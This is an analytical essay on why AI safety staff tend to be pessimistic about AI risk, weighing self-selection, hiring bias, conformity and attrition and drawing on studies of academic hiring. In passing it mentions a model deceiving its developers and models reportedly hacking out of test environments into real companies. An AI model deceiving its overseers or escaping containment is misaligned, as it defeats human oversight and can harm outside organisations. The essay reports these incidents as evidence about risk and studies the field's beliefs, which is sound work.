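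After leaving Google DeepMind, Turner said at a summit on 23 October 2026 that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He called the figure an intuitive judgement based on his experience in AI safety, and said the outcome "depends on what we do next". He also wanted the leading companies to slow their largest training runs.

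The 2024 essay gave no number, so the size of his change is unknown. If his estimate was 5% then, it rose by about 2.3 units of log-odds, which would take evidence nearly ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If it was 20%, it rose by 0.7 units, and evidence only twice as likely would be enough. The 2026 figure is also imprecise. In September, Turner had written in The Guardian that the chance of an AI takeover was roughly one in three, without giving a time limit in that passage. Both statements can be exact only if nearly every takeover would kill everyone and nearly all of the danger falls within the next ten years.

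Turner does seem to have changed his mind about at least one thing. In 2024 he saw no good evidence that language models would become an existential risk by themselves, without anyone prompting them towards a large task. In October 2026, EconoTimes reports, he said that AI would not need to be told to cause the catastrophe. However, the systems he was discussing in 2026 were not the ones he had defended. Axios describes "breathtaking leaps in autonomy" over the preceding year, so the kind of system Turner had set aside in 2024 had become what the leading companies build. He could have become much more worried without withdrawing any argument in the essay.

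Evan Hubinger, one of his opponents in 2024, replied that the critics had misstated the counting argument. Hubinger's "over 10%" is a minimum, so he may still be the more worried of the two, but nobody could have guessed their current figures from the sides they took.

A survey of Google DeepMind's safety staff in 2024 would probably have found Turner among the less worried, and a survey in October 2026 would not have included him. Neither survey could have shown that someone had become more worried and then left for another reason.

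### Learning from evidence and conforming to colleagues

Staff who become more worried after joining a pessimistic team may be responding to evidence about AI, such as an experiment in which a model deceives its developers, or they may be drifting towards their colleagues' estimate just because their colleagues hold it. The more researchers conform in this way, the less trust the field's average deserves. If 50 researchers put the risk at 30%, their agreement is informative if they reached that figure independently, but it adds little if 45 of them absorbed it from the other five.

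It makes no difference to the accusation that employers reject optimists. In either case the optimists got the jobs.

It can be hard to tell whether a person's estimate changed because of evidence or because of their colleagues' views. Suppose a team's typical estimate is 40%, and it hires one person at 5% and another at 80%. The table shows how the two new hires' estimates would change if both responded to evidence three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and how they would change if both moved halfway towards their colleagues' typical estimate on the log-odds scale.

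| | Hire who starts at 5% | Hire who starts at 80% | Gap between them in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At hiring | 5% | 80% | 4.3 |
| After learning | 14% | 92% | 4.3 |
| After conforming | 16% | 62% | 2.2 |

Shared evidence shifts everyone's estimates in the same direction and, if they interpret it alike, leaves the gap between them unchanged, while conformity narrows the gap. In this example, the optimist's estimate changes by almost the same amount either way, but the pessimist's rises with shared evidence and falls with conformity.

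A study of this kind would have to deal with noise, which can look like conformity. In the retest described earlier, which covered other topics, the correlation between people's answers four weeks apart was 0.61. With that correlation, a group of hires whose first answers averaged 2 units below the mean would average only about 1.2 units below it the next time, even if none of them had changed their mind. A study that compared estimates at hiring with estimates a year later could show a strong pull towards the team's view that was only measurement error. Asking each hire twice before they start work and using the second answer as the baseline would remove most of the problem.

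The timing of changes would also help to separate learning from the influence of the workplace. News about AI reaches every employer in the same week, so if staff at a pessimistic charity and an optimistic company both raise their estimates after the same incident, learning is the better explanation. If people's estimates change with their length of service, regardless of the news, the workplace is probably responsible. People who switch employers would be especially informative. If a researcher becomes more worried at one organisation and less worried at the next within a couple of years, new evidence is unlikely to explain both changes.

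Employers could also ask staff for both their own estimate and the one they would act on, as a commenter on the 2021 survey suggested. Deferring to colleagues is often sensible, and it should change the estimate people act on much more than their own. It would be more worrying if people's own estimates also moved towards the team's average while their reasons stayed the same.

Individual accounts are useful mainly for the reasons they give for a change of mind. In *The Education of a Doomer*, published on 8 September 2026, Borretti (2026) described going from "generally optimistic and excited about AI to being extremely concerned". The post explains what Borretti used to believe about each of economics, alignment, control and stagnation, why, and what changed. This looks the way learning should, with specific beliefs changing for specific reasons. But people are good at finding reasons after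 they have changed their minds, and even without an employer, a blogger may want to agree with readers and friends.

Some researchers change their estimates without any news or influence from colleagues, because they decide a possibility deserves more weight. In one online exchange, a safety researcher often cited as an optimist had estimated the risk at about 5%. On reflection, the researcher thought that worlds in which AI's abilities jump suddenly should perhaps add another 4 percentage points.

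The same researcher guessed that even 5% would be on the pessimistic side at the Future of Humanity Institute. But when ten people there answered a question about misalignment in 2021, their median answer was 15%. The questions differed, and the ten may not have been typical. Still, people can conform only to what they think their colleagues believe, and they may be wrong. If everyone on a team is privately worried but thinks the others are optimists, they could lower one another's estimates.

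For Turner, learning is the more natural explanation. He had publicly disagreed with much of his field while working in it, and he gave his estimate after leaving his employer. His 2024 position also implied that he should worry more if companies began training AI for agency. This evidence is not conclusive, because his Guardian essay appeared in the week after Coxon's resignation, when alarm about AI was widespread and a former insider with a high risk estimate could easily find an audience.

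Opinion has also moved the other way. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, written no later than March 2026, observes that some people had been getting more optimistic about alignment. Its sceptical writer thought they were arguing their case poorly, and objected that we can learn little from a pleasant model that discusses moral philosophy about systems trained for long periods to pursue distant goals. But the writer also trusted current models a good deal, mostly because they were too weak to seize power if they tried. That reason will stop applying as models improve, so estimates collected in March and October of 2026 could differ noticeably at an employer that had hired nobody in between.

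### Why senior staff might be more worried

In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan reports that Marks was posting in a personal capacity, in response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had made a similar remark, according to TechSpot (2026). Both remarks are impressions from the same conversation and neither included numbers, but Marks was well placed to know what senior colleagues say.

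If the pattern is real, it has at least four possible explanations, and a company could tell them apart using records that are easy to keep.

| Explanation | What happens | What the records would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | Managers promote worried people more often | Among people hired in the same year, those later promoted were already more worried beforehand |
| Attrition | Less worried people leave before they become senior | Leavers had lower estimates at hiring than people who stayed |
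| Access to information | Senior people see unreleased models and internal incidents | Estimates rise after promotion, or after someone gains access |
| Age of cohort | People who joined early were more worried from the start | Estimates differ by year of joining, even among people of the same rank |

Promotion would filter researchers by opinion inside the company, and critics of hiring practices should be as interested in it as in job interviews. The filtering need not be deliberate, since a manager who thinks researchers worried about AI risk choose better problems will promote them for their judgement.

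Access to information is a plausible explanation because the most capable models exist inside the companies first. Nolan reports that in September OpenAI told journalists it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Staff who work with such systems early have evidence that outsiders and perhaps junior colleagues lack. But the incidents Marks cited, in which models hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, were public by then.

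At Anthropic, the simplest explanation for the greater worry among senior staff is probably when they joined. The commentator Andrew Doyle recounts that the company's founders were former OpenAI researchers who left amid disagreements about OpenAI's direction. People who joined a small breakaway company in 2021 needed a stronger reason than people who join one of the world's most valuable companies today. Dario Amodei's reported doubts about newer employees' motives fit this explanation. If it is right, the worry among senior staff reflects who wanted to join five years ago and has little to do with seniority itself. It would also mean that the company has been hiring less worried people as it grows, which counts against the view that it screens them out.

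Attrition fits less well with the recent headlines. If worried people are the ones resigning, those who stay long enough to become senior should be less worried than average, but Marks reports that they are more worried. Either the public resignations are too few to matter in a large workforce, or a larger number of unworried people are leaving unnoticed.

Senior and new employees may also believe the same things and differ only in what they say. Senior people can sound alarmed with little risk to their reputations, while a new employee who wants to be thought sensible may keep a high estimate private. An anonymous poll by rank would show whether their estimates actually differ.

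### Different exit rates

Unequal departures can quickly produce a shortage of optimists. Suppose a safety employer hires 100 people, half of them optimists, and then hires no one else. Nobody changes their mind, but each year 20% of the remaining optimists and 10% of the remaining non-optimists leave.

| Years after hiring | Optimists remaining | Others remaining | Optimists' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
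| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| 2 | 32 | 41 | 44% |
| 3 | 26 | 36 | 41% |
| 4 | 20 | 33 | 38% |
| 5 | 16 | 30 | 36% |

The ratio of optimists to others is multiplied each year by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so after five years it is 0.89^5, or about 0.56. An outsider who knew that half of the applicants had been optimists, and who ignored departures, would conclude that optimists were only 56% as likely as others to get an offer, even though the employer had not filtered applicants by optimism.

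Changes of mind can make the shortage of optimists much worse. If each year one in ten of the optimists who stay raises their risk estimate above 10%, and nobody moves the other way, optimists make up only 20% of the staff after five years. Even then, most of the missing optimists would have left, but some would still be on the staff with higher estimates.

Real employers keep hiring, which limits how much departures skew their staff. If an employer hires the same number of people every year, half of them optimists, and optimists stay for an average of five years while everyone else stays for ten, the optimists' share eventually settles at a third. If the number of hires grows by 50% a year, the share settles at about 46%, because most of the staff are recent hires. Attrition should therefore have the most effect at old organisations that grow slowly. It is a poor explanation for a shortage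 of optimists at a fast-growing AI company, unless they leave at a far higher rate than in the example.

An employer would need several years to detect such a difference, even with 100 hires, and few safety organisations have ever hired that many people. In the first year, ten optimists and five others leave, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After five years, the totals are 34 optimists and 20 others, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

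### Resignations from AI companies

Optimists do not necessarily leave faster than pessimists. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has an obvious reason to stay at a charity trying to prevent that and to quit a company building AI. An optimist has less reason to accept a charity's salary and more reason to enjoy a company's.

Suppose a charity and a company start with the same number of staff, and half of each are optimists. At the charity, optimists leave at 20% a year and the others at 10%. At the company, the rates are reversed. After five years, optimists make up 36% of the charity's remaining original staff and 64% of the company's. A survey that pooled the two groups would show exactly half were optimists, as if nobody had left because of their views. Such departures would create the differences between employers that people tend to attribute to hiring.

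The best-known resignations have been those of worried employees at AI companies. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left the company in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026. *A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon followed on 8 September and quit the industry altogether. A week later, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels had resigned from Google DeepMind after raising concerns about safety. Chughtai warned that progress in AI might be outpacing alignment research, and Engels warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years.

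Coxon's case is the most famous, but it is weak evidence about safety teams. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, so a survey of safety staff would not have included him. He also gave no risk estimate of his own in the posts the press quoted. He called AI more dangerous than any other human activity and thought that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on improving the models, but someone with a low risk estimate could say the same. His comparison of the staff at the two companies also deserves some caution, because by TechSpot's dates he had spent three years at OpenAI and about two months at Anthropic.

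Coxon suggested that worried people stay at Anthropic because staff there believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Hubinger and Marks both endorsed much of what he said and kept their jobs. The same fear can lead one person to resign and another to stay to have some influence, and it is not obvious which response is more common.

People's reasons for leaving are also easy to misreport. Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over concerns similar to Coxon's, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. But Turner's own account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), attributes his departure to a contract Google had signed with the Pentagon that, in his view, did not properly restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He wrote that he "couldn't stay at Google in good conscience". He had spent months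 trying to prevent the deal. By his summary in TurnTrout's newsletter, he wrote 25 pages of alternative contract terms and organised a petition that more than 250 colleagues signed. His risk estimate may have added to his unease, but he would have objected to autonomous weapons even if that estimate had been 1%. Counting him as a pessimist driven out by fear of extinction would mean using his October estimate to explain a decision he made in June.

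Some researchers leave an employer but stay in the field. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic within weeks, which changed the mix of views at both companies but not the field's overall spread. Anthropic's founders had earlier left OpenAI as a larger group, and the 2021 survey may reflect their departure. None of the six respondents who named OpenAI was a pessimist on misalignment, but seven of the 16 who named no employer were, and some of those seven may have recently left OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers may therefore have seemed less worried in 2021 because the most worried had just left. The numbers are too small to establish this, and nobody knows who the 16 were.

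### Optimists who leave quietly

Public resignations don't represent all departures, just as public statements don't represent all staff opinion. Axios reports that Coxon's resignation post got 110 million views. A post by someone who thought the danger was modest and was leaving for a better salary would not have got that many views. A list of departures compiled from the news will therefore consist almost entirely of pessimists, even if optimists are leaving at twice the rate.

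The recent run of famous resignations may also be partly due to a larger audience. Fortune (2026) points out that when Sutskever and Leike left in 2024, much of the public took the turmoil at OpenAI for an internal corporate story. Sharma resigned in 2026, in the same months that polls showed American opinion turning against new data centres. By September, when Coxon posted, 64% of people in one poll opposed building them rapidly. The run of resignations does not show that worried staff are leaving more often than they did two years ago.

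The most prominent departure in the other direction was probably in 2025, when several researchers left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work throughout the economy. The founders almost certainly didn't think that speeding up automation would do more harm than good, and a low risk estimate would make that view easier to hold. But a low estimate isn't enough to explain the move. People start companies because they want to own or build something, or because they see an opening in the market, and an optimist could have stayed at Epoch AI, whose research doesn't require anyone to expect a catastrophe.

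Calling this a case of a nonprofit losing its optimists would require knowing how the founders' estimates compared with those of the colleagues who stayed, and whether the difference had made the job less attractive. Their choice of new employer doesn't show either of these things, since Hubinger fears extinction and still works for a company that builds some of the most capable AI in the world.

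## How other fields have separated self-selection from bias in hiring

Conservatives are scarce among American university staff, and the debate over why is much like the one about optimists in AI safety. Some people blame bias in admissions and hiring, while others think conservatives seldom want the job. The sociologist Neil Gross and several colleagues tested both explanations with an experiment and a study that followed teenagers into adulthood. Nobody appears to have used either method to study AI safety employers.

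### Fake students with a political past

Professors who turn away conservatives are unlikely to admit it in a survey. Researchers therefore use audit studies, which Gaddis (2018) describes in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* as field experiments for detecting discrimination when direct questions might not get honest answers. They typically send out applications from invented people who differ in one respect and compare the responses.

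According to Inside Higher Ed, Gross, Ethan Fosse and Joseph Ma posed as undergraduates and emailed the directors of doctoral programmes in top departments of sociology, political science, economics, history and English. The invented students had similar academic records. Some did not mention politics, and others said they had worked on Barack Obama's or John McCain's presidential campaign. Those who mentioned Obama got slightly more replies, and slightly sooner, but the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. UBC News' *Professors and politics* (2017) adds that they were too small to matter in practice.

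Peter Wood, in *A Flawed Experiment*, accepted the result but considered it "essentially worthless". One of his two reasons was that few American conservatives regard McCain as one of them. Gross and colleagues had already answered this objection, arguing that most professors would place McCain on the right and that a student who had worked for George W. Bush might have made directors suspect a hoax. They conceded that a Bush supporter, or a student planning conservative research, might have faced more bias.

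Wood also objected that directors of graduate study have no reason to discourage a polite, qualified enquirer, so any bias would appear later, in the admissions committee. This is only partly convincing, because emails from invented students can reveal bias. Milkman, Akinola and Chugh sent meeting requests to over 6,500 professors at 258 American institutions, varying only the names, and found widespread discrimination against women and minorities. But a meeting takes more of a professor's time than answering a question does, and bias based on race or gender may work differently from political bias.

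Bias at one stage of selection can also differ from bias at another. In *Understanding Discrimination in College Admissions*, fictitious applicants asked every admissions counsellor in the United States to waive the application fee. Counsellors favoured white applicants over Black ones, whereas earlier research on acceptance decisions had found a bias in favour of Black applicants. An AI safety employer might similarly favour optimists when answering enquiries but disfavour them after interviews, or the reverse.

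Gross and colleagues point out, in a footnote that Wood quotes, that some research traditions conflict with conservative ideas, so a reviewer who marks down a conservative scholar may be biased or may simply think the work is wrong. An interviewer who rejects an applicant for putting AI risk at 1% could likewise say that the estimate is wrong. An audit could measure how often such rejections happen, but judging whether they were unfair would require a view on whether 1% is a reasonable estimate.

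### What psychologists said they would do

Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers asked about discrimination directly. For *Political diversity in social and personality psychology* (2012), they twice invited all 1,939 people on the mailing list of the main American society for the field. The first survey drew 508 respondents and the second drew 292. Only 6% of the second group called themselves conservative overall.

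The second survey asked whether respondents would favour the more liberal of two equally qualified candidates for a job. It also asked whether a conservative perspective would count against a paper or grant application, and whether respondents would hesitate to invite a conservative colleague to a symposium. The table shows how many answered "somewhat" or more (4 or higher on a scale from 1 to 7).

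| Decision | Would do it themselves | Think colleagues would |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inviting someone to a symposium | 14.0% | 29.6% |
| Reviewing a paper | 18.6% | 34.2% |
| Reviewing a grant application | 23.8% | 36.9% |
| Hiring | 37.5% | 44.1% |

The National Association of Scholars' *Study Finds Conservative Professors Are Justified in Fears of Discrimination* reports that the researchers had expected much lower figures because the questions were "so blatant."

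The headline figure of 37.5% makes the bias sound stronger than the full set of answers does. The average answer on hiring was 2.9, below "somewhat". In addition, 85% of those invited did not take the second survey. The questions about papers and grants are also hard to interpret, because a reviewer who objects to any political slant would look biased against conservatives. Inbar and Lammers replied that this would not explain why the most liberal respondents were the most willing to discriminate. That pattern was strongest for hiring, where the problem of slanted work does not apply.

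They also found that conservatives were less rare than they seemed. In the first survey, 18% of respondents were conservative on economic issues, and respondents overestimated how liberal their colleagues were on economics and foreign policy. When the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked conservatives in an audience of more than 1,000 to raise their hands, only three did. If 6% of the audience were conservative, about 60 people could have raised their hands. Counting the safety researchers who publicly give low risk estimates could similarly understate how many privately hold them.

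### From stated willingness to actual hiring

The experiment and the survey can both be right. Psychology was not one of the five disciplines in the experiment, and people may treat a stranger's enquiry more generously than a candidate for a permanent post. The survey's hiring question also concerned a choice between equally qualified candidates, which may be uncommon.

Suppose a panel of five must choose between a liberal and a conservative of equal merit. Each member has a 37.5% chance of always backing the liberal in a tie, and otherwise tosses a coin. The liberal then wins 82% of the time, because majority voting amplifies a bias that several members share. But if only one contest in ten is a tie, and politics plays no part in the others, the liberal wins only about 53% of all contests. So panel members could admit to a real bias that had little effect on who got hired.

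Stated willingness can also understate discrimination, because people may hide a preference they are ashamed of or mark a candidate down without realizing why. Inbar and Lammers thought their figures were probably too low, and pointed out that respondents expected their colleagues to discriminate more than they said they would themselves. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because respondents to the first survey had overestimated how liberal their colleagues were on some issues, and those in the second may have overestimated their colleagues' bias too.

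### Conservatives who never apply

Gross attributes the liberal majority to self-selection. He argues that conservative undergraduates decide not to pursue academia because it has a reputation for being liberal, according to ArtsJournal's *Claim* (2013). Times Higher Education's *Liberal US academics keep their politics to themselves* reports that he regards the email experiment as "reasonably strong evidence" that most social scientists and humanists in leading departments try to keep politics out of their judgements.

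Gross and colleagues studied who enters academia using data on 90,000 American adolescents from 1994–95. About 550 of them had enrolled in doctoral programmes by 2007–08, when they were 24 to 32, according to the National Association of Scholars' *Unnatural Selection*. The Harvard Crimson reported that liberal college students were more likely than others to attend graduate school.

A cohort study can compare people who entered a field with people who did not, while a survey of existing staff cannot. It is good evidence that much of the political gap in academia opens up before anyone applies for a job as a professor, but weaker evidence of why. Students enrol only after a department admits them, so enrolment figures reflect both their choices and the department's. Academia's reputation among conservatives may also be partly deserved. A conservative who avoids graduate school after hearing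 how a department treated a friend looks the same in the data as one who would rather work in business.

Gross told The Harvard Crimson that the research showed "no direct discrimination against conservatives" in applications to graduate school. That claim goes further than the experiment supports, because the directors were answering enquiries and did not choose whom to admit.

### Philosophers who believed first

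Critics who liken safety researchers to theologians assume that people held the belief before they chose the career. Philosophers of religion are a good group for checking this, because the PhilPapers surveys have measured the beliefs of philosophers in every specialism. In the 2009 survey, 72% of the 47 specialists in religion were theists, compared with 12% of other philosophers. About a quarter of the theists specialised in religion, compared with fewer than 2% of the other respondents. Among those who chose either theism or atheism in the 2020 survey, 78% of specialists in religion and 17% of other philosophers were theists.

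In philosophy, the specialisation rates in 2009 differed by a factor of about 15. Self-selection could produce the AI safety field's high average if researchers who put AI risk at 50% were only 2.6 times as likely to enter the field as those who put it at 5%. That would be much weaker self-selection than seems to happen in philosophy.

The surveys alone can't show whether belief or the choice of field came first. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject and how their beliefs had changed. Religious upbringing or identity motivated 44%, though only 7% mentioned wanting to defend or spread their faith. Of the 85 theists, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics, while 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers. Without these conversions there would have been about 86 believers instead of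 85, so conversions explain almost none of the theist majority.

De Cruz recruited volunteers through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and relied on their memories. The sample would have missed people who lost their faith and then lost interest in the subject, so attrition could still have contributed. Hiring could have too, because 30% of the respondents worked at faith-based institutions, some of which may prefer to hire believers. But even if all of them were theists, 43 of the other 97 (44%) would be too, far above the share among philosophers in general.

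A similar questionnaire for safety researchers would be easy to run. It could ask when they first thought seriously about AI risk, what they believed then, and whether their estimate had changed by the time they applied for a safety job. Their memories would be less reliable than records made at the time, but even rough answers would help separate people who were worried before they entered the field from those who became worried at work.

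### Similarity among colleagues

Schneider's model predicts that attraction, selection and attrition will make colleagues alike. Comparing people within and between firms can show whether colleagues are alike, but not why. MIRI's 2021 answers have the same limitation. An experiment on job choice can isolate attraction, because no employer has chosen anyone yet. The early experiment mentioned at the start found only weak support for attraction.

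Separating all the causes requires measurements of the same people at several points. The figures in this table are invented:

| Whose estimates, and when | Standard deviation in log-odds | Cause of the fall from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who could apply | 2.0 | |
| Applicants, when they apply | 1.7 | Attraction |
| People hired, when they applied | 1.5 | Selection |
| Those still there after three years, when they applied | 1.3 | Attrition |
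| The same people, after three years | 1.0 | Changes of mind |

Researchers could most easily overlook the fourth row. It uses the original estimates of the people who stayed, so their later changes of mind can't affect it. Without it, researchers couldn't distinguish an employer whose dissenters had left from one whose dissenters had come to agree with their colleagues.

An employer would also have to track the average estimate at each point, since a soft filter can shift the average without changing the spread. The employer would have to ask people twice at each point to allow for noise in their answers.

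### An audit of safety employers

The email experiment would be fairly simple to copy:

1. Write an enquiry from a promising researcher, with one version that puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%, another that puts it at 50%, and a third that gives no figure.
2. Send each employer one version, chosen at random.
3. Record whether the employer replies, how quickly, and whether it suggests applying or having a conversation.
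4. Compare the results across versions.

The field is too small for this experiment to work well. If 120 employers each received either the 5% or the 50% version, the experiment could reliably detect a fall in encouraging replies from 50% to 25%. Detecting a fall to only 40% would take about 770 employers.

An invented applicant would also be easy to expose. Serious candidates for research posts often have papers, code or forum posts that a hiring manager can look up, and many have a referee the manager knows. An applicant with none of these might be rejected for that reason alone, whatever their risk estimate. Managers at different organisations also talk to one another, and discovering a hoax would damage trust in a field that depends on it. Gross's emails caused considerable irritation when the deception came out.

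Choosing an estimate would raise the argument about McCain again. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% and wants to spend a career reducing it may be too close to the mainstream to provoke any bias. One who puts it at 0.01% might provoke bias, but would have to explain why they wanted the job.

A better version would use hiring staff from several employers who had agreed to take part. Researchers could remove the names from old applications, insert a randomly chosen risk estimate into each, and ask the staff to score them without knowing which detail varied. Fifty assessors scoring 20 applications each would produce 1,000 scores. Assessors who know they are in a study may be fairer than usual, but their scores would be closer to their actual behaviour than their answers to a question about whether they would discriminate.

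### Records of applicants

Applicant records would probably provide the most information for the least effort. Universities already allow research on theirs. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) used admissions data for economics doctorates from 2013 to 2019. A safety employer could collect applicants' risk estimates in confidence and compare how far optimists and pessimists advanced in the hiring process.

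The comparison should start with everyone who applied and follow them through each stage, because looking only at the final interviews would miss optimists rejected earlier. Ability should be measured by something an assessor's opinion could not have influenced, such as an automatically marked coding test. If interviewers gave optimists lower scores because they disliked their views, and the employer then made offers strictly by interview score, optimists and pessimists with equal scores would be equally likely to get offers. An analyst who adjusted for those scores would wrongly conclude that the employer had not filtered out optimists.

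Old applications might supply some of the data if independent readers could judge applicants' views from their written answers. But many applicants would not have mentioned a probability, and some would have written what they thought the employer wanted to read.

Referral hiring can leave no rejected applicants to compare with the person hired, as when a manager offers a job to a former colleague without advertising it. No later analysis can fill that gap, so employers would need to record whom they considered and how they heard of each person. Small organisations that pooled their records would need common definitions, and an outside researcher to hold the data because a few details could identify a rejected applicant.

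### Following people from before they apply

A cohort panel would begin with a large group of machine learning students who had not yet chosen a career. Each year, researchers would ask the students for their risk estimates, their interest in safety work and how they expected safety employers to treat them. The researchers would also record who applied for safety jobs, who got offers and who accepted them.

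Most of the group would never enter the field. On the earlier figures, at most about 1 in 275 authors in AI-related fields became a technical safety researcher. At that rate, a panel would need about 27,500 people to yield 100 safety researchers. A panel of students who had attended an introductory course on AI safety could be far smaller, but it would miss everyone who had already decided against the subject. The wait is also a problem because the employers and the usual risk estimates could change a great deal before the students finished their degrees.

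Researchers could learn more from a panel by changing who applies. For *Does Encouragement Matter in Improving Gender Imbalances in Technical Fields?* (2016), Unkovic, Sen and Quinn randomly chose half of 3,945 graduate students and sent each of them two personal emails encouraging them to apply to a statistics conference. A safety employer could send similar emails to a random half of the students in the panel, saying that it welcomes people with low risk estimates.

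If the emails led many more optimists to apply, some had probably been staying away because of the reception they expected. The employer's decisions about the extra applicants would then show whether that worry was justified. This could separate self-selection from hiring decisions, because the emails would change who applied without changing how the employer chose, provided the managers didn't know who had received one. The extra applicants might also be less experienced than usual, so a low success rate would not by itself prove bias.

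### Asking people who leave

An exit survey would cover attrition. The employer would record each person's estimate when they joined, and an independent researcher would contact them a few months after they left. The researcher would ask for their current estimate, their reasons for leaving and whether their views had made the job harder. People who stayed would have to answer the same questions, because complaints from leavers would do little to explain why they left if their former colleagues had just as many.

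Managers' impressions would be a poor substitute. In Inbar and Lammers's second survey, conservatives reported a much more hostile climate than liberals did, with an average rating of 4.7 on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.9 for liberals. The more liberal respondents were, the less they believed that conservatives faced hostility. Fewer than 20 of the respondents were conservatives, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Optimists on a worried team might likewise face hostility that their colleagues don't notice.

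Small numbers would again limit what anyone could learn about a single employer. If 15% of the field's roughly 1,100 full-time staff left their jobs each year and 40% of them replied, there would be about 66 replies a year across the whole field. People who moved to another safety job might be cautious because they may need a reference from the employer they are criticising. Those who left the field would risk less by being frank, but would be harder to find and less likely to care about a survey on AI risk.
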